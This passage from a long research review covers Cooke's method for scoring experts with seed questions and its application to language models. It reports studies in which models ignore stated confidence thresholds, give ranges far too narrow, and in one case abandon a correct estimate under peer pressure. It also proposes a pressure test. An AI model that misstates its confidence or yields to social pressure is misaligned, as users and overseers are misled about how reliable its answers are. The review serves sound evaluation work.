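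Moon asked for stated confidence in a separate conversation without a threshold, so the study does not show whether the threshold changed stated confidence. Models' decisions to answer were only weakly related to their stated confidence. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that followed the rule exactly would show a difference of 100 points.

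The models mostly ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy. In another test, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

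Larger models may respond better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always abstains.

### Steady confidence that does not guide decisions

Confidence does have some influence on what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' confidence, using both token probabilities and stated confidence, before giving them the option to abstain. This avoided the problem of order in *I-CALM*. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted when models would abstain, and in one model it was a cause of abstention. Large models also abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but they did not apply the threshold accurately. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when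 it needed only 10% confidence to answer.

These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if models use confidence to decide which answers to withhold but not how many. A model might reliably withhold its least certain answers first, yet set its cut-off at 20% confidence when the penalty calls for 90%. It would then do well on a test of whether confidence predicts abstention and badly on a test of whether it follows the announced penalty.

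A model's stated confidence can stay stable under pressure but have little effect on what the model does. If a user writes "only answer if you are 90% sure," the answer may still have less than a 90% chance of being right. Frequent abstention does not show that a model is weighing the risk either, since a single line about the format of the reply can also cause it.

Developers can have software decide whether to give the model's answer by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. This guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but it helps only if the confidence is calibrated for the questions being asked. Moon tried it with P(True), after adjusting the values to match accuracy on one set of trivia questions. On a second set about more obscure subjects, with a threshold of 75%, the software let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have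 by always abstaining.

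## Cooke's method for scoring and weighting experts

Governments and engineers often need figures that nobody has measured, such as how likely a reactor part is to fail or how far melting ice will raise the sea. They ask experts to estimate these figures, and then have to decide whose confidence to trust. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts with his "classical model", which scores each expert on questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to those who score well. Scientists have since used it to assess volcanic hazards on Montserrat, foodborne disease and the future of the ice sheets.

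### Seed questions and ranges

Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, which test how well she judges her own uncertainty. One seed question in a US study of foodborne disease asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the true figure was 200). The expert gives three numbers for each question. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first (her 5% quantile), a 50% chance that it is below the second (her median) and a 95% chance that it is below the third. If she answers 50, 180 and 600 to the beef question, she is 90% confident that the figure is between 50 and 600.

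Good seed questions come from the expert's own field but have answers that the expert can't look up. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) gives the population of Venice as an example of a bad seed question, because experts answer general-knowledge questions no better than other people do, and their answers don't predict how well they will judge matters in their field. According to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), the best seed questions call for predictions in the expert's own field that can soon be checked against an official report. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Most studies use about ten seed questions, though Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

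### Statistical accuracy

The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After *N* seed questions, the analyst counts the share of true values that fell in each range. Call these shares *s*₁ to *s*₄ and the expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄. The gap between them is their relative entropy:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

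It is 0 if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent of one another, 2*N*·*I* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her statistical accuracy is the chance that such a variable would be at least as large as the value she got:

$$C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \cdot I\big)$$

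In other words, it is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and the true values fall in her four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so

$$I = 2 \times 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45} \approx 0.139 - 0.094 \approx 0.044.$$

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 40 gives 1.78. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds this about 62% of the time, so her score is 0.62. The table compares her with other invented experts.

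| True values in each range | What happened | 2*N*·*I* | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Slightly too many misses | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | No misses | 4.21 | 0.24 |
| 1, 14, 4, 1 | Medians mostly too high | 5.88 | 0.12 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Half the true values missed | 20.43 | 0.00014 |

The last expert said she was 90% sure each time, but her ranges contained only 10 of the 20 true values, a typical sign that ranges are too narrow. Ranges that are too wide are harder to detect, because even a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges would contain all 20 values about 12% of the time.

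This score measures the strength of the evidence that an expert is miscalibrated, whereas expected calibration error measures the size of the miscalibration. An expert with shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 would score 0.83 with 10 seed questions, 0.62 with 20 and 0.03 with 100, although her ranges are equally good in each case. Analysts comparing two studies therefore use the smaller study's *N* in the formula for both.

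A small number of seed questions reveals only large differences in calibration. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) used simulations to compare a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten.

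The score can also penalize an expert for medians that are exactly right. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges for ten questions. The one with four exactly correct medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are all well above 0.05.

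### Information, the cut-off and the weights

An expert can be statistically accurate but give ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score measures how far her probabilities depart from a flat distribution. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of this interval that her four ranges take up, her information score on that question is

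$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

The analyst averages this over the seed questions. When the experts' answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the ranges on a logarithmic scale.

For a percentage that could be anywhere from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite her wide 90% range, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

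The weight of expert *e* is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that her statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off α:

$$w_e \propto C_e \times \text{Inf}_e \times \mathbf{1}[C_e \ge \alpha]$$

The last term is 1 if she reaches the cut-off and 0 if she doesn't. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, but statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. So an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

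Analysts can fix the cut-off in advance, for example at 0.05. More often they try each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and keep the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of accuracy and information scores. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions. The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from less than one in a hundred million to 0.45. Two experts passed the cut-off, with products of 0.124 and 0.068, so they received about 65% and 35% of the weight. Their combined forecast had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, higher than either expert's own score. Giving all nine experts equal weight produced a statistical accuracy of 0.04 and 90%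 ranges that were 34% wider on average.

The method averages the experts' probability distributions, not their quantiles. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives a range that covers both views. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the medians of their combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

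### Why honest ranges should pay

Experts who know that their scores determine their influence may be tempted to report whatever scores best. Cooke's rule rewards honesty only in the long run and only for averages across questions, whereas a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards it on every question. As the number of seed questions grows, false quantiles make 2*N*·*I* grow without limit. The expert's accuracy eventually falls below the cut-off, and she gets no weight, however informative her ranges are. The proof assumes that the expert treats the questions as independent.

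Ten seed questions are far too few to count as the long run. In Cooke's simulations with that many, a perfectly calibrated expert had an average accuracy score of 0.44, and an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time averaged 0.36. Suppose an expert has well-calibrated, bell-shaped beliefs about a set of percentages, and on each question she is 90% sure that the value lies between 30 and 70. The table shows roughly what she could expect if she stated narrower ranges, with the cut-off left out of the calculation.

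| Range she states as 90% | Chance that it contains the truth | Average accuracy score | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 34.4 to 65.6 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 39.8 to 60.2 | 60% | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.15 |

An expert who mildly exaggerated her confidence would slightly raise her expected score, but severe exaggeration would lower it a lot. With few seed questions, the method discourages gross overconfidence but does not guarantee that experts score best by reporting their true beliefs.

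*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) also asks whether experts have an incentive to answer each question honestly. The proof covers only the overall shares, so it does not rule out dishonest answers that cancel out. With 20 seed questions, an expert could get a perfect accuracy score by giving enormous ranges on 18 of them, nine with medians that are obviously too high and nine with medians that are obviously too low, and deliberately missing once in each direction on the other two.

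Cooke accepts this because he thinks rules that score each question separately have a worse fault. He imagines two people forecasting rain on 1,000 days. Both use ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.083 compared with 0.168.

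Whether this is a fault depends on what the forecasts are for. The second forecaster discriminates perfectly between wet and dry days, so anyone who knew her record could convert her forecasts into certainties. But someone who took her 45% at face value would carry an umbrella on many dry days. Cooke's score suits users who have to take each figure as stated, but it doesn't reward recognizing which days will be wet.

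### How well experts do

Most experts score badly on statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015 and found that only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, while about a third scored below 0.0001. Analysts normally brief experts on the scoring beforehand, so expecting to be scored is not enough to make most experts well calibrated. However, these studies had no unscored comparison group, and the experts might have done even worse if they had not expected to be scored. The method's main benefit comes from identifying the few experts who are well calibrated, but in about a fifth of the studies no expert scored above 0.05.

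Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights are worthwhile only if they beat equal weights, which take much less work. On the seed questions used to set the weights, they usually do. Cooke's 2022 summary covers 58 studies with 615 experts. Performance weights gave higher statistical accuracy than equal weights in 45 of the studies, more information in 56 and a higher product of the two in 53. This comparison is biased towards performance weights, because analysts choose the cut-off to maximize that product on the same questions.

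A fair test would use the questions of interest, but their answers rarely become known. They later became known for only two of the 45 studies conducted up to 2006. Researchers have instead set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested those weights on the rest.

Clemen held out one seed question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

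Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised, but argued that holding out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. His later papers illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. If the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Holding out one tail leaves an extra head among the remaining tosses, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. That forecast is then scored against the held-out tail. Holding out a head causes the opposite mistake, so the weighted forecast leans the wrong way every time, whereas on fresh tosses it would do so only half the time.

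Later studies, including one that Eggstaff and his co-authors published in 2014, held out larger groups of questions. The table shows how often performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and information in these studies, some of which overlap.

| Analysis | Questions held out | Studies | Performance weights won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and co-authors | Every possible split | 62 | 45 |
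| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 49 | 42 |

The third row comes from *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), and the fourth from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of getting 42 or more out of 49 would be about one in five million.

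Performance weights outperformed equal weights in these tests because their forecasts were more informative. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 across the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so Cooke and colleagues conclude that the method makes forecasts much more informative without sacrificing accuracy.

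The tests are too small to establish the second part of that claim. Using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights leaves only two out of ten for testing. Even with five test questions, Cooke's simulations gave a mildly overconfident expert an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated one. In 2013, Cooke recommended keeping at least eight questions for testing, but Colson and Cooke later chose the 80% split because weights based on only a few questions are unstable. With so few seed questions, researchers can't measure both the weights and the results well.

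Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights, which produce wider ranges. But some evidence for performance weights does not depend on information scores. Eggstaff and his co-authors found that the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of their 75 million held-out predictions. Many of these predictions overlapped, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

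Cooke and colleagues also compared medians, but on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted forecasts did, and 1.46 times as large as equally weighted distributions did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions, which requires no seed questions.

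### Whether skill lasts, and other objections

A broader objection is that nobody can measure expertise reliably enough to justify unequal weights. Bolger and Rowe made a version of this argument, and Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance.

Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences in experts' performance were due to chance. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If the differences were due to chance, the real panels should resemble the scrambled ones. The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of its scrambled versions in 20 studies, when chance would produce two or three. The differences were therefore mostly real, although the researchers estimate that they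 may have been noise in about a fifth of the studies.

Cooke and colleagues argue that this also refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten seed questions are too few to show who is better. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

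Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the interval used for the information scores. When Hanea and Nane removed one such expert from an earlier ice-sheet panel, the combined forecast's statistical accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

Performance weights work best when the panel includes at least one very good expert. In the 49 studies, performance weights scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on held-out questions (accuracy multiplied by information) when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was lower. But in one study, known as San Diego, equal weights did better on average however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the performance weights. They suggest that analysts could test performance weights on held-out questions in each study and use equal weights if performance weights fail.

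### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In Cooke's original procedure, an analyst interviews each expert alone, so no expert hears a senior colleague's answer first. Some analysts now hold workshops instead. Hanea and Nane note that discussion beforehand can clear up ambiguous questions but also lets dominant personalities and reputations influence the answers. Three other well-known protocols rely more on exchange between experts and do not require seed questions.

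In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organizer circulates everyone's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own. The experts don't know which answer came from the most senior person, but pressure to conform remains because they can see what the majority answered. If the experts don't converge, the organizer can average their final answers.

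The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings experts together with a facilitator. The experts first write down their judgments privately, then compare and discuss them. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This lets experts accept a group answer without giving up their own views. However, they know who is arguing for what, and the facilitator has to stop the most senior or confident person from dominating the discussion.

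IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates under code names, discusses why they differ, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then state how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

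| Protocol | Contact between experts | Who can see whose answer | How the final answer is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's method | None needed | Only the analyst | Weights based on seed questions |
| Delphi | Written feedback over several rounds | Answers are anonymous | Convergence or averaging |
| SHELF | Open discussion | The group discusses judgments openly | Agreement on an impartial observer's view |
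| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Estimates carry code names | Averaging, with or without performance weights |

If experts respond like the people in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, writing down a private first estimate may protect them from conformity but encourage them to defend what they wrote. This defensive bolstering should be less likely in Delphi and IDEA, where an expert can change her estimate without anyone else knowing, than in SHELF, where she changes it in front of colleagues.

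## Testing language models with seed questions and elicitation protocols

Cooke's method requires only three numbers per question, so an analyst can apply it to a language model as easily as to a person. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use models in place of experts. They told models to play an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, and compared the models' distributions for typical effect sizes in psychology with those of six human researchers. They also asked the models for December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities, to find out how many real observations an analyst would need to predict the weather as well as the models did. They used one model at a time and did not weight models by their performance. Later studies have measured how often models' ranges contain the true value.

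### How often models' ranges contain the truth

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% range. Depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The invented expert in the earlier table whose 90% ranges contained half the true values had a statistical accuracy of 0.00014, so these models would do very badly under Cooke's scoring.

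Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Higher reasoning effort made the ranges wider on average but did not significantly change how often they contained the truth. It did improve some models' estimates. For example, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort. These comparisons are rough because models often failed to give a usable answer, and how often they failed depended on effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed on 89% of questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens before answering, and on none at high effort.

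Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to decide how wide its ranges should be. They set aside 30% of the questions and divided the model's error on each by the width of its range. They then chose *q* so that about 95% of these ratios were at or below it. On the remaining questions, the new range extended *q* times the original width on either side of the model's estimate. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

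Hobor and colleagues report that *q* was typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as making the ranges two to five times as wide. By their formula, however, the corrected range extends *q* widths in both directions, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. The method also stretches all of a model's ranges on a topic by the same factor, so it can't identify which ones were too narrow. It guarantees coverage only if new questions resemble those used for the correction, so a factor calculated from neutral conversations might not work once a user has threatened the model.

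Other studies have also found ranges that are too narrow, with one important exception:

- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.
- *CausalDS* (2026) asked twelve models to estimate the effects of causes from data.
- *Predictive Credit* (2026) tested forecasts of machine-learning experiments.
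- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven models to forecast figures in the news, with access to older articles.
- Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, mostly randomized trials, and asked them to forecast the results.

| Study | Stated level | True values inside the range |
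|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% |
| *CausalDS* | 95% | 39% |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46% to 54% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62% to 79% |
| Vivalt | 80% | about 80% |

Vivalt's good result may have several causes. Her models were newer, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and they read a detailed plan of each study. Her prompt also told them to allow for sampling error, which people and models might otherwise forget. Her 80% ranges also depend less on rare extremes than 95% or 99% ranges. The models gave wider ranges for results that were harder to predict.

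Models may not distinguish well between high levels of confidence. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges, these contained the true value 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively. Wider ranges are not necessarily better calibrated. In *Predictive Credit*, giving the model fuller background material instead of a plain description made its ranges 21% wider, but they contained the true value no more often.

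### A Delphi panel made of models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced every participant in a Delphi study with a language model. Five copies of one model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and each gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy runs the usual rounds of anonymous feedback and revision, and the result is the mean or median of the final estimates. When panellists give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the method combines their distributions with equal weights and does not use seed questions to weight the panellists.

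Lorenz and Fritz first tested estimates they could check. They showed a panel the success rates of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, withheld one, and asked the panel to estimate it. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panellists' "plausibility ranges" contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Each panel answered only once, so the tests did not measure whether discussion helps.

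Three studies of human experts were repeated with language models. In one, experts estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with help from models of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. Agreement was worse on open-ended quantities. When asked how many attackers would be active if they had the most capable model, GPT-5.1 estimated 27, human experts 30 and Opus 4.1 175. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human figure.

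Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because the experts may be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some workshop participants worried that simulated experts had not been empirically validated, although many wanted to see the idea tested.

### What goes wrong when the expert is a model

A model's training data may include the answers to the seed questions, since analysts like to take these from official reports, which are probably in the data. The model could then give very narrow, correct ranges on the seed questions but be badly overconfident on the questions of interest.

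The best protection against memorization is to use questions whose answers became public after the model's training data ended, as Qin and Andriushchenko did, and to switch off web search. Analysts have to check the dates carefully, because a study's earlier findings may already be public. Vivalt excluded studies for this reason, and her models recognized some of their results. If analysts must use older questions, they can test for memorization. Lorenz and Fritz asked models to recall agents' scores on one benchmark without any other information. The errors were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large as in the main test, so the models had not simply memorized the answers.

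Copies of a model also provide very little independent information. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough estimates from 15 open models. The errors of two answers by the same model to the same question had a correlation ρ of 0.906. The number of independent estimates that *N* such answers are worth is

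$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

so 30 copies are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error almost unchanged. An analyst who took the resulting agreement as a sign of accuracy would be mistaken.

Using different models helps a little. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, made more similar errors. Changing the persona varies the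 answers less than changing the model. In Lorenz and Fritz's study of ransomware, different personas on one model gave estimates 2.4 points apart before discussion and 0.5 points apart afterwards. Different models given the same persona differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterwards.

A model's answers can also depend heavily on wording, and all the copies may misread a question in the same way. In the ransomware study, panellists read on a fact sheet that 30% of victims paid and that their payments averaged $550,000, then had to estimate the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who paid. Four of the five panellists on each model instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

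This case also shows social pressure within a panel. One Opus 4.1 panellist interpreted the original question as the human experts did and estimated $575,000, but lowered its estimate to $275,000 when shown that it was unusually high. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently.

### Correcting for seeds that share a surprise

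Cooke's statistical accuracy score assumes that the seed questions are independent. Suppose eight seed questions are about the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. A worldwide surge in violence could push all eight true values above an expert's ranges. She would seem to have been wrong eight times, although she failed to foresee only one event.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) corrects for dependence between seed questions by estimating its strength from features the seeds share, such as region, period or type of quantity. In its simplest form, the correction replaces the number of seeds *N* in Cooke's formula with a smaller effective number.

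In three published studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 seeds in the earlier table counted as 11 independent ones, the expert whose ranges missed half the true values would score about 0.01 instead of 0.00014.

In Calleo's simulations, 4.3% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with 20 independent seeds, compared with 24.8% when the seeds were strongly dependent. The correction reduced the higher figure to about 10%. It can't fully remove the problem, because one set of true values isn't enough to tell whether an expert was biased or the world changed unexpectedly. The corrected scores did not improve combined forecasts in the simulations, so they are mainly useful for judging the strength of the evidence against an expert.

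The problem may be worse for language models. Questions resolved after a model's training data ended are the best protection against memorized answers, but the data also lacks everything that happened between that cutoff and the resolution. One unexpected recession or war in that period could change the answers to many seed questions at once. A good set of seeds should therefore cover unrelated subjects as well as recent events.

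### Whether elicited probabilities match a model's choices

In a medical experiment, Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities a model stated with the decisions it made in separate conversations. They developed two tests of whether the probabilities and decisions agree. First, if a stated probability contains all the model's information about a diagnosis, the model's decision should not help predict the true diagnosis once the probability is known. Second, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should move consistently towards treating the patient as ill.

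All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed the test of whether the model's stated probability contained all its information about the diagnosis. Adding the model's decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Decisions clearly followed the stated probabilities in nine combinations and clearly went against them in one.

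The tests don't require assumptions about how the model values different outcomes. But a model could pass them while skilfully misreporting its probabilities. Yamin and colleagues used only neutral prompts. Running the same tests after a threat could show whether the threat changed only the reported figure or the decision too.

### A proposed seed-question test under pressure

Nobody appears to have published a test of how pressure changes a model's scores on seed questions. The following design is a proposal.

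The researcher chooses seed questions on unrelated subjects, with answers that became public after the model's training data ended. In the neutral condition, the model gives its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question in a new conversation. The researcher then makes five copies of that conversation and adds a different message to each, so that no conversation contains more than one kind of pressure. In every message, the researcher asks for the three quantiles again.

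| Condition | What the message adds | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | Nothing | Neutral |
| Threat | "If you get this wrong, I'll cancel my subscription." | Re-ask |
| Flattery | "You're the best forecaster I've ever worked with." | Re-ask |
| Speaker-free assertion | "The value is 640." | Re-ask |
| Claimed authority | "I've worked in this field for 20 years. The value is 640." | Speaker-free assertion |

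Asking the question again controls for the effect of the extra turn. The assertion with no stated speaker is needed because Islam and colleagues found that a bare statement can sway models more than claimed authority does. The researcher tosses a coin to choose which end of the model's first range to assert, so the asserted value carries no information about the truth. The model has no way to detect this, so giving the claim some weight may be reasonable.

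Suppose a researcher runs the test with 20 seeds. All the counts in this table are invented.

| Condition | True values in the four ranges | Inside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Re-ask | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Flattery | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Threat | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 | 0.10 |
| Speaker-free assertion | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 | 0.006 |
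| Claimed authority | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 11 | 0.0009 |

Statistical accuracy fell by a factor of nearly 700 from the neutral condition to the authority condition. Most of the fall came from the assertion alone, with no speaker attached, and adding the claim of expertise changed the result on a net total of one seed question. Without the speaker-free condition, the fall might be mistaken for deference to experts.

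Even the effect of the assertion is uncertain. Suppose that on four seeds the model's range contained the true value after the re-ask but not after the assertion, and that on one seed the reverse happened. If the assertion had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. These 20 seeds therefore provide little evidence that the assertion did anything, even though statistical accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.006.

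This paired comparison needs at least six seeds to change, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Correcting for the design's five comparisons raises that minimum to eight. The table shows how often 20 independent seeds would detect a real effect at the 5% level in the best case, where pressure only moves true values out of the range.

| Real fall in the share of true values inside the range | Chance of detecting it |
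|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% |
| 20 points | 20% |
| 30 points | 58% |
| 40 points | 87% |

Twenty seed questions could reveal a collapse in calibration but not a moderate decline, so a result of "no significant difference" would be only weak evidence that calibration had held. The researcher would need about 80 seeds to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 10 points.

Twenty seed questions would be more useful for detecting changes in the width of the ranges. If the effect on width varied moderately between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of the ratio of widths), a test with twenty seeds would have an 80% chance of detecting an average narrowing of about 28%. But narrower ranges would not prove that calibration had worsened, because the model's medians might also have become more accurate.

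A score for each seed would combine both kinds of information. For a 90% range from *l* to *u* and a true value *x*, the interval score is

$$S = (u - l) + 20 \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the range}),$$

where the distance is 0 if *x* is inside. Lower scores are better. Qin and Andriushchenko use a version based on logarithms, so that questions with large numbers don't dominate the average. This score would also work for models that are already very overconfident without pressure. Their statistical accuracy would be close to zero in every condition, which would leave it almost no room to fall.

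Repeating each conversation ten times would reduce random variation in the model's answers, but it would not replace more seeds, because the repetitions would share most of their errors. Ten repetitions of 80 seeds under six conditions would take 4,800 model calls. Lorenz and Fritz made 3,715 calls for about $530, so the calls should be affordable, and the main difficulty would be finding 80 unrelated questions whose answers the model could not have seen.

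## Whether calibration training holds under pressure

Prompting a model to criticise itself does little to improve its calibration, so researchers have also tried training. Some reward the model for stating accurate confidence. Others teach it to keep its answer when a user objects, which might prevent the errors that leave its confidence too high.

### Rewarding honest confidence

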